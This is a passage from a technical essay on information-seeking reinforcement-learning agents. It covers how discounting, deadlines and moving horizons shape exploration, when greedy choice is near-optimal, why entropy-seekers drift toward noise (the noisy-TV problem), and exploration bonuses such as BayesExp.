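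The agent is indifferent at a discount factor of 1 only if both sources stay available. If using one destroyed the other, the agent would compare 1 bit with $6\gamma^3$ bits and choose B whenever $\gamma$ was above 0.55, including at 1.

Dividing both gains by a thousand would not change the point at which the agent switches from preferring one to preferring the other. Discounting therefore hurries an agent with a thousandth of a bit left to learn just as much as one with a thousand bits left.

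*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) shows the same trade-off in an experiment with rewards. The agent knew its environment and could take a reward of 4 at any step or work for six steps toward a reward of 1,000. With a discount factor of 0.4 or less, it always took the small reward and collected 792 over 200 steps. With 0.6 or more, it always worked toward the large reward and collected 33,000. At 0.5, it switched erratically between the two. For the stated rewards, working toward the large one becomes the better plan at a discount factor of about 0.36, which suggests that the planner, which only samples possible futures, missed the better plan at 0.4.

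A constant discount factor makes the agent equally patient at every age. With a factor of 0.99 per step, the next 459 steps always carry 99% of the weight. Under power discounting, where a gain at step $t$ has weight $t^{-\beta}$, the agent grows more patient as it ages. With $\beta = 2$, it must look ahead about 99 times its own age to cover 99% of the weight. This agent takes A first if it meets the choice between A and B at step 10 or earlier, but takes B first from step 11 on.

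### Deadlines, interruptions and sources that expire

An agent with a fixed lifetime counts all gains within that lifetime equally and ignores any that come later. Sun and colleagues show that such an agent maximizes its lifetime total by planning at each moment for the steps it has left.

A deadline makes the agent hurry only when it has no time to spare. With 1,000 steps to live and three useful buttons to press, it can wait 997 steps without losing any information. With a coin of unknown bias, each step it waits means one fewer toss. Waiting one step loses only what the last toss would have taught, about 0.0007 bits, but that is enough to make an exact maximizer start at once.

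With fewer than four steps left, the agent in the earlier example takes A, since it cannot finish B. With exactly four, it takes B and gives up A. With five, it can collect both in either order, and with six or more, it can waste a step and still collect both.

A constant chance of interruption works like discounting. Sun and colleagues interpret the discount factor as the chance that the agent stays in its environment for another step, so an agent with a known 10% risk of removal per step chooses as if its discount factor were 0.9.

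If the agent does not know the risk, its patience changes with experience. Suppose it considers every risk between 0 and 1 per step equally likely. Its chance of surviving $n$ steps is then

$$\int_0^1 (1-\lambda)^n\, d\lambda = \frac{1}{n+1},$$

and after it has survived $k$ steps, its chance of surviving $n$ more is $(k+1)/(k+n+1)$. At first it takes A before B. After five steps it is indifferent, and after six or more it takes B first, because its survival so far is evidence that the risk is low.

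An agent that has no deadline and does not discount still has reason to hurry when a source will expire, but only to collect that source. If A disappears after three steps, taking A first yields 7 bits and taking B first yields 6. If B disappears after the fourth step instead, taking B first yields 7 bits and taking A first yields only 1. Uncertain expiry has a similar effect. If A has a 10% chance of vanishing at each step and B is permanent, taking B first loses $1 - 0.9^4$, or about 0.34 bits, on average, while taking A first loses nothing. Once the agent has collected A, it can again postpone B without losing information, and may do so forever.

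### A fixed end date and a moving horizon

Many planners look a fixed number of steps ahead, and after acting they look the same number of steps ahead again, so their horizon never gets closer. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) shows that this can fail badly, using an agent that looks two steps ahead and can claim a reward at any time. The reward starts at 1/2, then grows to 2/3, 3/4 and so on toward 1. The agent always prefers to wait one more step for the next, larger reward, so it never claims any.

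An information source can have the same structure. Suppose a photograph develops slowly, and looking at it permanently stops the development. After $n$ steps of waiting, it is legible with probability $(n+1)/(n+2)$ and, if legible, reveals 1 bit. An agent with a moving two-step horizon never looks. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 looks after two waits, when the discounted gain peaks at about 0.61 bits. An agent with a fixed lifetime looks on its last step. An undiscounted agent with an endless life has no best policy, because waiting longer always improves the chance of a legible picture but waiting forever yields no information.

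The agent with the moving horizon is time-inconsistent: it abandons its own plans even when everything goes as expected. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent avoids this in every environment exactly when, at any age, the weights it gives future steps are a constant multiple of the weights it gave those steps at the start. A fixed lifetime meets this condition, but a moving horizon doesn't, because the step just beyond it has no weight now and full weight one step later. Among rules that depend only on how far away a gain is, only a constant discount factor meets the condition. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) uses a fixed finite lifetime to avoid time inconsistency.

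Lamont and colleagues observed this kind of procrastination with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward's weight is inversely proportional to one plus a multiple of the delay. At one setting, the agent planned at each of 200 steps to take the small reward now and start working toward the large one on the next step, and it never started.

*Time consistency and moving horizons for risk measures* (2009) points out that an agent that foresaw its own changes of plan could no longer stop planning at its horizon. To predict tomorrow's choice, the agent has to consider everything up to tomorrow's horizon, which is a day further away. The same applies to each later day, so the agent has to look ahead into the distant future.

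An agent with a short moving horizon may also never collect some of the available information. If it looks three steps ahead, it takes A and then finds no plan with any value, because B's 6 bits are always one step beyond its horizon. Unless it completes B's preparation by chance, it never collects those 6 of the 7 available bits. An agent with a discount factor of 0.5 also favors early information, but it still values B at 0.75 bits and goes on to collect it.

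### Why the largest gains need not come first

Some knowledge is useful because it gives access to more. Suppose the secret number also opens a cabinet. Entering the number on a keypad unlocks the door, and looking inside on the next step reveals a card with one of $2^{20}$ equally likely patterns. The prior entropy is 23 bits. If the agent has a lifetime of five steps, its best plan is to press the three useful buttons, enter the number and look inside. Its expected gains are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 20 bits, so after four steps it has collected only 13% of the total.

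A greedy agent, which always chooses the action with the largest expected gain on the current step, also presses the three buttons. It then has no reason to enter the number, because entering it teaches the agent nothing in itself. For the same reason, an agent that looks only one step ahead has no reason to open a cover over the buttons.

Sun and colleagues compared planned and greedy exploration in a simulated world of 60 states. At each end was a cluster of five states with randomly generated transition probabilities, and a corridor of 50 states connected the two clusters. The agent had two actions. In the corridor they moved it predictably, while in the clusters it had to learn their effects from experience. Each run lasted 4,000 steps, and there were four explorers:

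- One chose its actions at random and had trouble crossing the corridor.
- One used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-term value of each action from experience, with information gain as the reward. It stayed in the first cluster, because the corridor had almost nothing to teach after a few attempts and entering it came to look worthless.
- The greedy explorer traveled back and forth between the clusters.
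- The planner also traveled between them, and it learned clearly faster than the other three, especially early on.

The evidence is a graph of one typical run with no printed totals, so it supports the ranking but not a numerical estimate of the advantage. Greedy exploration did not get stuck here as it did at the cabinet, probably because an action's expected gain falls each time the agent tries it, so the agent shifts toward actions it has tried less often.

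Exact planning was not feasible. The cost of a full search grows as the number of actions times the number of possible observations, raised to the power of the number of steps ahead. With 2 actions and 60 observations, five steps already give about 25 billion sequences, and the corridor alone is 50 states long. The planner therefore used a shortcut. For each state $s$ and action $a$, it solved

$$\tilde q(s,a) = g(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} \tilde q(s',a'),$$

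where $g(s,a)$ is the expected gain from one more try and $p(s' \mid s,a)$ is the predicted chance of moving to state $s'$. An exact planner would also account for how its beliefs will change along the way, whereas this one treats them as fixed until its next real observation.

The shortcut becomes more accurate as the agent ages. Sun and colleagues prove that the ratio of the exact value to the approximate one tends to 1, provided the agent can get from any state to any other. This happens because one more observation hardly changes the beliefs of an agent that has already made many. Planning for information therefore gets easier late in life, at least in such worlds.

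Sukhija and colleagues combine the two approaches. Their agent plans for information within each episode but chooses each episode's policy greedily, without considering how it will affect later ones. They note that planning across episodes is hard even when the dynamics are known.

### When greedy choice is nearly optimal

Greedy choice works well when returns diminish. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, prove a version of this for an agent that chooses tests one at a time and sees each result before choosing the next. A measure of benefit is adaptively submodular if the expected benefit of any given test never rises as the agent collects more results. If, in addition, no test ever has a negative expected benefit, then choosing $k$ tests greedily achieves on average at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the average benefit of the best policy with $k$ tests.

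Suppose the best policy with $k$ tests could add at most $G$ to the agent's current benefit. Because returns diminish, none of its tests can be worth more on average than the best test available now, so that test is worth at least $G/k$. Each greedy choice therefore closes at least $1/k$ of the remaining gap between the agent's benefit and the best policy's. After $k$ choices, at most $(1-1/k)^k$ of the original gap is left, which is less than $1/e$. With twice as many tests as the best policy, the greedy agent is guaranteed 86% of that policy's benefit.

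For tests without noise, the total prior weight of the candidates ruled out is a suitable measure of benefit. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, explain that choosing tests greedily by information gain is equivalent to choosing them by this measure when the goal is to identify the true candidate. The greedy agent then needs on average at most

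$$\ln\frac{1}{p_{\min}} + 1$$

times as many tests as the best policy, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest prior weight of any candidate. For the eight secret numbers the factor is about 3.1, although greedy choice is in fact optimal there. If the smallest weight is $2^{-100}$, the factor is about 70. An infinite list of candidates has no smallest weight, so the guarantee does not apply to it.

Information gain does not always diminish. When a toss of the 80-to-20 coin reduces the lead from two to one, the expected gain from the next toss more than doubles.

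Noise can also make greedy choice among different tests perform badly. Golovin and colleagues treat each possible pattern of errors as a separate candidate, so an environment becomes a group of candidates and the agent only needs to find the right group. In problems of this form, several tests together can reveal much more than they do separately. They construct cases with $n$ candidates in which greedy information gain needs on the order of $n/\log n$ times as many tests as the best policy. *Sequential Information Maximization* (2015) proves that greedy choice can still come close to the maximum information gain under persistent noise, where repeating a test does not correct its error, but only if the noise leaves the possible results distinct enough.

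Golovin and Krause also warn that their theory does not directly cover actions that change the world being tested. It therefore does not directly cover the cabinet, where entering the number changes what the agent can see. The theory also excludes treasure hunts, in which groups of clues reveal a location together but a single clue may be worthless. Golovin and Krause prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a modest fraction of the best result for such problems in general, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

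### The shapes of a learning life

An agent that keeps returning to the same source does most of its learning early. Sun and colleagues show that another observation of the same kind never yields more information on average than the first. The 80-to-20 coin, for example, supplies 94% of its one bit of information in the first ten tosses. In individual cases, though, a late run of unexpected results can make the coin informative again.

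An agent delays learning if the richest source of information needs preparation and the agent is patient enough to start with it. Discounting raises the amount that source must yield. An agent that barely discounts will choose a 100-step project over a source that yields 1 bit per step if the project yields more than 100 bits at the end. With a discount factor of 0.99, the project must yield at least 172 bits.

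An agent learns in bursts if it has several sources of information that each need preparation. If the sources are independent and each stays as the agent left it, an agent with a constant discount factor works through them from highest index to lowest. It therefore leaves sources with long preparation or small yields until last, so late in its life it may learn little for long periods between sudden gains. These periods can be of any length, because the prior entropy limits only the expected number of large gains.

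## Whether the agent drifts toward noise

An exact knowledge-seeking agent ignores pure noise at every age, even when it has almost nothing left to learn, though it may spend its late life studying random processes whose odds it does not yet know. An agent that seeks surprise ends up watching noise, because a source such as a detuned television can surprise it at every step while it learns nothing. Agents that can only estimate their information gain are at greater risk of drifting toward noise late in life, when an error too small to matter earlier can outweigh everything they still have to learn.

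### Ignorance and noise

An observation can be hard to predict because the agent does not know which environment it is in, or because the environment itself is random. Write $\mathrm{Ent}(\xi)$ for the entropy of the next observation as the mixture predicts it, and $\mathrm{Ent}(\nu)$ for the entropy it would have if the agent knew that $\nu$ was true. Then

$$\mathrm{Ent}(\xi) = \underbrace{\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu \,\|\, \xi)}_{\text{ignorance}} + \underbrace{\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\mathrm{Ent}(\nu)}_{\text{noise}}.$$

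This follows from the definition of the divergence. $\mathrm{KL}(\nu \,\|\, \xi)$ is the average of $\log_2 \frac{1}{\xi(e)}$ minus the average of $\log_2 \frac{1}{\nu(e)}$, with observations drawn from $\nu$. Averaged over the candidates, these two averages become $\mathrm{Ent}(\xi)$ and the noise term. The ignorance term is the expected information gain. In machine learning, ignorance is usually called epistemic uncertainty and noise is called aleatoric uncertainty.

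| Source | Unpredictability (bits) | Ignorance (bits) | Noise (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button that reports an unknown digit | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Coin that favors heads or tails by 80 to 20, direction unknown | 1 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| The same coin, direction known | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Coin that the agent knows to be fair | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Learning removes an agent's ignorance about its environment but not the noise in it. An entropy-seeking agent values both sources of unpredictability, so it gets 1 bit of value from every toss of a coin it knows is fair, forever. A knowledge-seeking agent values only the reduction of its ignorance, so it gets nothing from that coin, even on the first toss.

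### Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA

Orseau proposed an entropy-seeking agent in 2011. *AIXIjs* describes two versions of it. Shannon-KSA scores an observation $e$ at $\log_2 \frac{1}{\xi(e)}$, its surprise in bits, and Square-KSA scores it at $-\xi(e)$. The names come from the expected scores, which are the Shannon entropy $\mathrm{Ent}(\xi)$ and the negative sum of squares $-\sum_e \xi(e)^2$.

Adding 1 to Square-KSA's score at every step does not change the agent's choices, and the score becomes $1 - \sum_e \xi(e)^2$, the probability that two independent draws from the agent's prediction would differ. This probability is 0.5 for a fair coin and just below its upper limit of 1 for a screen that shows one of $2^{20}$ equally likely patterns. Shannon-KSA's score has no upper limit and is 20 bits for the same screen.

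In a deterministic world, neither agent can drift toward noise. If every candidate environment predicts each observation with certainty, the noise term is zero and the agent is uncertain only about which environment it is in. Shannon-KSA's expected score then equals the expected information gain, so its lifetime total cannot exceed the prior entropy. The same limit holds for Square-KSA's adjusted score, because $1 - x$ is never more than $\log_2 \frac{1}{x}$ for a probability $x$. Once either agent has nothing left to learn, no observation can surprise it. Leike and Hutter note that in deterministic computable environments the entropy-seeker, like KL-KSA, eventually does as well by its own measure as an agent that knew the environment from the start.

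They also point out an exception for cases where some programs on the agent's list may hang and show nothing. The probabilities of the possible observations then add up to less than one, and the entropy-seeker can count the missing probability as surprise. Suppose one action would reveal which of two equally likely programs is running, but each program produces output after that action only a tenth of the time. After another action, both programs show the same digit half the time and nothing otherwise. Multiplying each observation's surprise by its probability gives $2 \times 0.05 \log_2 20 = 0.43$ for the useful action and $0.5 \log_2 2 = 0.5$ for the useless one, so the entropy-seeker chooses the useless one. Rescaling the probabilities to sum to one corrects this, giving 1 bit for the useful action and 0 for the useless one.

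Rescaling does not help in a stochastic world. Adding up the split over $m$ steps gives

$$\text{expected total surprise} = \mathrm{Ent}(w) - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\xi}[H_m] + \text{expected total noise}.$$

The prior entropy limits the surprise that comes from learning, but the total surprise from noise can grow for as long as the agent lives. An agent that tosses the 80-to-20 coin 1,000 times expects about 723 bits of surprise, of which 1 bit is knowledge. An entropy-seeker therefore has no late-life phase in which little reward is left to gain.

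How soon such an agent turns to noise depends on how many bits the noise yields per step. Suppose a discounting Shannon-KSA can press the buttons that report the secret number's digits or watch a lamp that flickers at random, on average one step in a hundred. The lamp yields 0.08 bits per step, so the agent first presses the three useful buttons, which yield 1 bit each, and then watches the lamp forever. Until it turns to the lamp, it behaves the same as a knowledge-seeker. If the lamp is replaced by the screen with $2^{20}$ patterns, the agent never presses a button, because each press would yield 19 fewer bits than watching the screen.

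### The noise tile

Aslanides tested this in *AIXIjs* by placing a noise tile next to the agent's starting position in a 10-by-10 maze. The tile gave the agent observations drawn uniformly from a set so large that each one was less probable than anything the agent expected to see elsewhere. Each agent design ran 50 times for 200 steps. The entropy-seekers, Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA, stayed at the noise tile and stopped exploring, while KL-KSA explored the maze normally. The result appears only as a graph. Aslanides and colleagues say they built the maze to trap the entropy-seekers, so the experiment shows that such a trap exists but not how often an agent would meet one.

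In a second experiment, which had no special tile, the only noise came from the reward dispenser. The dispenser gave a reward on 75% of the steps an agent spent there, which amounts to 0.81 bits of noise per step for an agent that knew the dispenser's location. The table shows the percentage of reachable tiles each agent had visited after 200 steps, with the standard deviation across runs.

| Agent | Only the dispenser's location unknown | Each tile's contents and payout chance unknown |
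|---|---|---|
| KL-KSA | 77.2 ± 20.6 | 98.8 ± 0.9 |
| Square-KSA | 66.2 ± 27.4 | 86.9 ± 7.8 |
| Shannon-KSA | 65.9 ± 29.6 | 72.7 ± 10.0 |

In the simpler model, the entropy-seekers stayed on the dispenser once they found it, because it was the last source of surprise in the maze. KL-KSA wandered at random after finding the dispenser, which explains some of its lead in that column. Its lead in the richer model is better evidence, because KL-KSA still had something to learn on every tile.

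Shannon-KSA's low score in the richer model probably has a second cause. The planner needs a value for the largest total a plan could have, which the programmer has to guess for Shannon-KSA. Aslanides explains that a guess that is too low makes the agent chase ever less likely events, while one that is too high leaves the planner unable to tell plans apart.

In the same maze, both entropy-seekers collected more reward than an agent designed to maximize reward. They did well because the only source of noise was also the only source of reward. Aslanides could not explain in *AIXIjs* why the reward-seeker did poorly, and raising its planning budget from 600 simulations to 2,000 made little difference.

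### Noise whose odds are unknown

KL-KSA gives no value to noise when every candidate environment assigns it the same probabilities. But when a random process has unknown probabilities, the agent gains real knowledge by observing it. For example, the agent can learn a coin's unknown bias by tossing it. With a uniform prior, the next toss after $n$ tosses yields about $0.72/n$ bits, as calculated earlier, so the gain shrinks but never reaches zero.

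Late in the agent's life, a noisy source may be its best remaining source of knowledge. Suppose the secret number has 20 binary digits, each with its own button, and the agent can also toss a coin of unknown bias. If the agent discounts future information, it presses the 20 buttons first, because each yields 1 bit and the coin's first toss yields only 0.28. It then tosses the coin for the rest of its life. After 10,020 steps, 10,000 of them coin tosses, it has gained about 26 bits, of which about 6 came from the coin. A few observations can exhaust a deterministic source, while a noisy one keeps yielding a little information for much longer, so the agent's attention shifts toward noisy sources as it ages, even though noise itself has no value to it.

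A television can hold the agent's attention for much longer than a coin. If the screen has 1,000 pixels, each lighting up independently with its own unknown probability, the next frame after $n$ frames yields about $720/n$ bits. The 10,001st frame still yields 0.07 bits, more than a single coin yields after ten tosses. Someone who saw KL-KSA watching this screen after 10,000 frames might conclude that it had the entropy-seeker's weakness.

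The two agents would behave differently if they had several screens, or several coins. A knowledge-seeker prefers the coin it has tossed least, because the gain from another toss of a well-studied coin depends almost entirely on how many times the agent has already tossed it. It spreads its tosses evenly, and if someone adds a new coin, it switches to that one. An entropy-seeker settles on the coin that seems closest to fair.

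Unpredictability in itself hardly affects the knowledge-seeker's choice. Suppose an agent starts with a uniform prior over each lamp's chance of lighting, then sees one lamp light on 50 of 100 steps and another stay dark on all 100. It expects to gain about 0.0070 bits from its next look at the flickering lamp and about 0.0060 bits from its next look at the dark one. The dark lamp will almost certainly stay dark, but the agent still does not know whether its chance of lighting is zero, one in a hundred or one in a thousand. To Shannon-KSA, the next look at the flickering lamp is worth 1 bit and the next look at the dark one about 0.08 bits.

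### Why small errors matter most late in life

Few practical agents can compute their information gain exactly, and an estimate may assign a small positive gain to noise. Suppose an agent correctly estimates the gain from tossing a coin of unknown bias but assigns 0.001 bits per step to watching a television from which it can learn nothing. The gain from the first toss is 279 times the television's estimated gain, so the error does no harm at first. But the coin's gain falls as $0.72/n$, where $n$ is the number of tosses, so after about 720 tosses the television has the higher estimated gain.

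From then on the agent watches the television instead of tossing the coin, so the coin's gain stays just below 0.001 bits. If the error is constant, the agent never goes back to the coin. With an error of $\delta$ bits per step, the agent switches to the television after about $0.72/\delta$ tosses.

| Error per step (bits) | Tosses before noise looks better | Knowledge collected by then (bits) |
|---|---|---|
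| 0.01 | 72 | 2.5 |
| 0.001 | 720 | 4.1 |
| 0.0001 | 7,200 | 5.8 |
| 0.00001 | 72,000 | 7.5 |

The designer has to cut the error to a quarter of its size for the agent to collect one more bit. The agent's loss also depends on which coin it abandons. With the 80-to-20 coin, a toss is expected to yield less than 0.001 bits once the lead reaches six, which takes about ten tosses on average. An agent that turns to the television at that point misses only 0.003 bits. With the coin of unknown bias, the information it misses has no limit if the agent lives forever.

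An exact agent can rank its options however small its gains are, but near the end the values are so small that a very small error can change the ranking. Rescaling the values as they shrink does not help, because it enlarges the error by the same factor.

An error that shrinks as the agent watches the noise does less damage, but how much less depends on how fast it shrinks. If the error is $0.72/k$ bits after $k$ steps in front of the television, the agent divides its time equally between television and coin. If the error starts at 0.72 bits and halves at each step, the agent will have watched the television for only ten steps by the time it has tossed the coin 1,000 times. If the error is $0.72/\sqrt{k}$ bits, it will have watched for a million steps by then. An agent can therefore spend nearly all its late life on noise even if the error tends to zero.

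### The noisy-television problem

Practical curious agents had a cruder version of this problem. Many early designs rewarded the agent for prediction error, on the assumption that an agent predicts badly where it has more to learn. Randomness keeps the error high permanently, so such an agent behaves much like an entropy-seeker. Hou, An and Du (2025) take the name "noisy-TV problem" in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* from a 2018 paper by Yuri Burda and colleagues, though Jürgen Schmidhuber had discussed the issue in 1991. The noise may come from a television that is already on when the agent finds it, or the agent may hold the remote and produce new noise whenever it presses a button.

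The 2018 paper also introduced random network distillation, which is still a common method. A fixed neural network with random weights converts each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict that list. The prediction error is the agent's bonus. Because the first network never changes, it adds no noise, and the bonus fades as observations become familiar. But the agent can still keep getting a bonus from a screen that never repeats itself, because the observations can stay unfamiliar.

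If the noise is equally strong everywhere, a bonus that includes it may still rank the options correctly, because the noise adds the same amount to each one. The distortion is worst when some places are noisier than others. Caron and colleagues compared the two cases in Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In one version they added the same noise everywhere, and in the other they made it stronger at high speeds and near the valley floor.

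They estimated information gain with an ensemble of $M$ neural networks, each of which predicts a probability distribution for the next state and reward:

$$\text{estimated gain} = \mathrm{Ent}\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\Big) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathrm{Ent}(p_i).$$

This again separates ignorance from noise, with the networks in place of the candidate environments. If the networks agree on how random an outcome is, they contribute nothing to the estimated gain, however random the outcome is. As a car driven at random gathered data, the estimated gain fell toward zero along nearly the same curve in both versions. Prediction error and total entropy leveled off well above zero, and the entropy was higher where the noise was uneven.

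Caron and colleagues then let agents plan with these bonuses in runs of 1,000 steps. With estimated information gain, the agent solved the task in 18 of 20 runs under uneven noise and 17 of 20 under even noise. With total entropy, it solved the task in 8 runs under uneven noise and 10 under even noise. The advantage under even noise suggests that errors in the networks' estimates matter as well as the noise itself. The runs were short and the task had a reward at the end, so they test how well the agent ignores noise while it still has plenty to discover.

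### Rewarding progress instead of error

Hou and colleagues avoid estimating the noise. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, rewards the agent when its predictions improve, which makes it a relative of Schmidhuber's compression progress. The agent periodically retrains a network that predicts the next observation. A second network learns how large the prediction error used to be, on average, before the latest round of training. The reward for a step is

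$$r = \text{expected log error of the previous model} - \text{log error of the current model}.$$

Television static is as hard to predict after training as before, so its average reward is zero. The second network provides an average because comparing two models directly on one observation can give a negative value even when the agent has learned something.

For noise with a bell-shaped distribution, Hou and colleagues prove that an idealized version of this reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain. Under a further condition, the reward is zero exactly when the gain is zero. They call the reward a monotone indicator of information gain, but the theorem does not limit how large it can be for a given positive gain. A source with a tiny gain could therefore produce a disproportionately large reward, an error that matters late in the agent's life.

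The simplest test used images of handwritten digits. One starting image always led to the same image again, while another led to a random digit from 2 to 9. The rewards for both fell to about zero after roughly 150 training steps. A rival method that subtracts an estimate of the noise from the prediction error needed about 400 steps and favored the random images until then. A method that rewards observations unlike those in memory never stopped favoring them.

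In another version of Mountain Car, Hou and colleagues removed the original reward and gave the agent an extra control that could produce noise. One setting froze the car and showed the agent random numbers instead of the car's true position and speed. The table shows how much of the space of positions and speeds each method covered, averaged over five runs.

| Method | What it rewards | Coverage without noise (%) | Coverage with noise (%) |
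|---|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | Improvement in prediction | 76.5 | 67.0 |
| Ensemble | Disagreement among models | 91.2 | 61.0 |
| Episodic novelty (EDT) | Distance in time from remembered states | 82.2 | 53.5 |
| Random network distillation | Error in predicting a fixed network | 45.5 | 28.0 |
| Prediction error on controllable features (IDF) | Error on what the agent can affect | 90.9 | 12.8 |

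Noise hurt the learning-progress method the least, but three of these rivals did better than it in the quiet version. Its lead over the ensemble in the noisy version is uncertain because its results varied by 14.6 points between runs. The IDF method's drop from 90.9% to 12.8% is much too large to be due to chance.

The pattern was similar in a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit. The agent using learning progress visited 1,434 of them when one wall showed random pixels and 1,340 when standing still replaced its view with a random photograph, the best result in both cases. Without noise, the episodic novelty method did slightly better.

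In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the learning-progress reward declined as the agent exhausted the rooms it could reach. At about 20 million steps the agent entered a part of the game it had never seen, and the reward jumped. Late in the agent's life, a good estimate has to stay low in the presence of noise and rise at once when the agent finds something new.

### Penalizing noise

If noise earns exactly zero once learning is over, so does everything else, and the agent has no reason to stay away from it. Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, break this tie by subtracting a penalty for noise. Their agent, PRIME, aims to maximize

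$$\text{information gain} - \lambda \times \text{expected noise}.$$

While the agent has much to learn, the information gain can outweigh the penalty. As the gain shrinks, the penalty becomes the larger term and the agent prefers actions with predictable results.

The penalty can discourage an agent from learning, because a great deal of knowledge is about noisy things. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the first toss of a coin of unknown bias scores $0.28 - 0.5 \times 0.72 = -0.08$, and every later toss also scores below zero. An agent that followed this formula exactly and could wait quietly instead would never toss the coin. PRIME's working reward is more lenient, because it ignores noise below a certain scale and reduces or cancels the penalty when the agent's next few steps are expected to reveal something new.

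PRIME also illustrates the opposite error, which is to undervalue real knowledge. Furutanpey and Dustdar measured disagreement among five networks that predict future returns and found values of around $10^{-7}$, because networks that learn from shared targets come to agree whether or not they know much. This error is as dangerous late in life as overvaluing noise, since the agent only compares the two. PRIME therefore relies on a count of how often the agent has tried each action in each situation. The count covers only the parts of the situation that the agent can influence, so random changes elsewhere do not make a familiar situation look new.

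PRIME was tested in two small grid worlds, with 15 runs of each. In one, the agent could catch butterflies that moved at random, and PRIME caught 3.47 per episode. Random network distillation caught 3.26, random movement 2.29 and an agent driven by model disagreement 1.72. The other was a maze without noise, where PRIME at its best reached the exit in 79% of episodes, while random network distillation and the disagreement agent reached it every time. We can learn little from these results about avoiding noise, because the penalty was switched off in 70% of training batches with butterflies and 94% in the maze, so PRIME was mostly seeking novelty.

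Late in training, once the maze was familiar, every agent that explored for its own sake largely stopped reaching the exit, even though there was no television to distract it. PRIME's success rate fell to 4%. An agent trained on the task's own reward kept reaching the exit in 14 of 15 runs.

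## Reward-seeking agents whose exploration fades as information runs out

A designer who wants an agent to do useful work can have it seek reward and use expected information gain only to decide when to explore. If it explores only when it expects to learn enough, and can expect to learn only a finite amount in total, its exploration must fade. BayesExp, Inq and BoMAI are theoretical designs built on this idea, and all three start from a prior with finite entropy.

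### Why a reward-seeker can stop exploring too soon

A Bayesian reward-seeker such as AIXI explores when it expects exploration to increase its reward, but it may stop exploring permanently while something valuable is still undiscovered. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* contains an example. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives no reward until some unknown step $i$ and a reward of 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to action 1 never giving a reward, and probability $\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$ to each starting step $i = 0, 1, 2, \dots$. Its discount factor is 0.9.

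At step 0, trying action 1 once is worth 0.5875 on a scale from 0 to 1, while never trying it is worth 0.5, so the agent explores. Suppose it tries action 1 at step 100 and receives nothing. The probability that action 1 ever gives a reward has fallen to 1/103, and another try is worth at most 0.455, which is less than the 0.5 for never trying it again. Taking action 0 teaches the agent nothing, so it never goes back to action 1. If action 1 starts giving rewards at step 200, the agent gets half the reward it could for the rest of its life. Orseau called this the "good enough" effect, and he proved that every Bayesian reward-seeker whose list contains all computable environments suffers from it in some environment.

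Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined what such an agent lacks. Let $V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h)$ be the discounted reward that policy $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$ after history $h$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let $V^*_{\mu}(h)$ be the most that any policy could expect from the same position. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment on its list, the gap

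$$V^*_{\mu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})$$

tends to zero with probability one. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of the gap over its life so far tends to zero. With two slot machines, one better than the other, the weak version lets the agent return to the worse machine forever, provided that it does so on a vanishing share of its steps.

Both versions compare the agent with the best it could do from its current situation. An agent that has fallen into an inescapable trap therefore counts as optimal, since no agent could do better from inside the trap.

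An asymptotically optimal agent generally has to keep exploring forever, because the world may change after it stops. It also has to explore for many steps at a time, because some changes become visible only at the end of a long sequence of actions. The relevant length is the effective horizon $H_t(\varepsilon)$, the number of steps ahead that carry all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the discount weight.

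### BayesExp explores in bursts

Lattimore's 2013 thesis introduced BayesExp, which combines AIXI with KL-KSA and uses a threshold $\varepsilon_t$ that falls toward zero as the agent ages. At step $t$, the agent calculates the largest expected information gain that any policy can achieve over the next $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps.

- If the answer is more than $\varepsilon_t$ bits, the agent follows the best information-seeking policy for all $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps.
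- Otherwise, it takes one step of the policy with the highest expected reward and then calculates again.

Lattimore's theorem, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* states it, is that BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal if $H_t(\varepsilon)$ never shrinks as the agent ages and

$$\frac{H_t(\varepsilon_t)}{t\,\varepsilon_t} \to 0.$$

The condition comes from counting bursts. Every burst that begins before step $T$ has an expected gain of more than $\varepsilon_T$ bits, because the threshold was at least that high when the burst began. Bursts never overlap, so their expected gains add up to at most $\mathrm{Ent}(w)$, and the agent can expect at most $\mathrm{Ent}(w)/\varepsilon_T$ of them. None is longer than $H_T(\varepsilon_T)$ steps. The expected share of exploring steps is therefore at most

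$$\frac{\mathrm{Ent}(w)\, H_T(\varepsilon_T)}{T\, \varepsilon_T},$$

which tends to zero under Lattimore's condition. In the true environment the limit is $1/w(\mu)$ times as large, but it still tends to zero.

The largest share of steps that the agent should expect to spend exploring depends heavily on the choice of threshold. The table gives this maximum for an agent with 100 bits of prior entropy and a discount factor of 0.99.

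| Steps lived | Threshold $t^{-1/4}$ | Threshold $t^{-1/2}$ |
|---|---|---|
| $10^8$ | 4.6% | No limit below 100% |
| $10^{10}$ | 0.18% | No limit below 100% |
| $10^{12}$ | 0.007% | 14% |
| $10^{14}$ | 0.0003% | 1.6% |

A threshold of $1/t$ falls too fast for the argument to give any useful limit.

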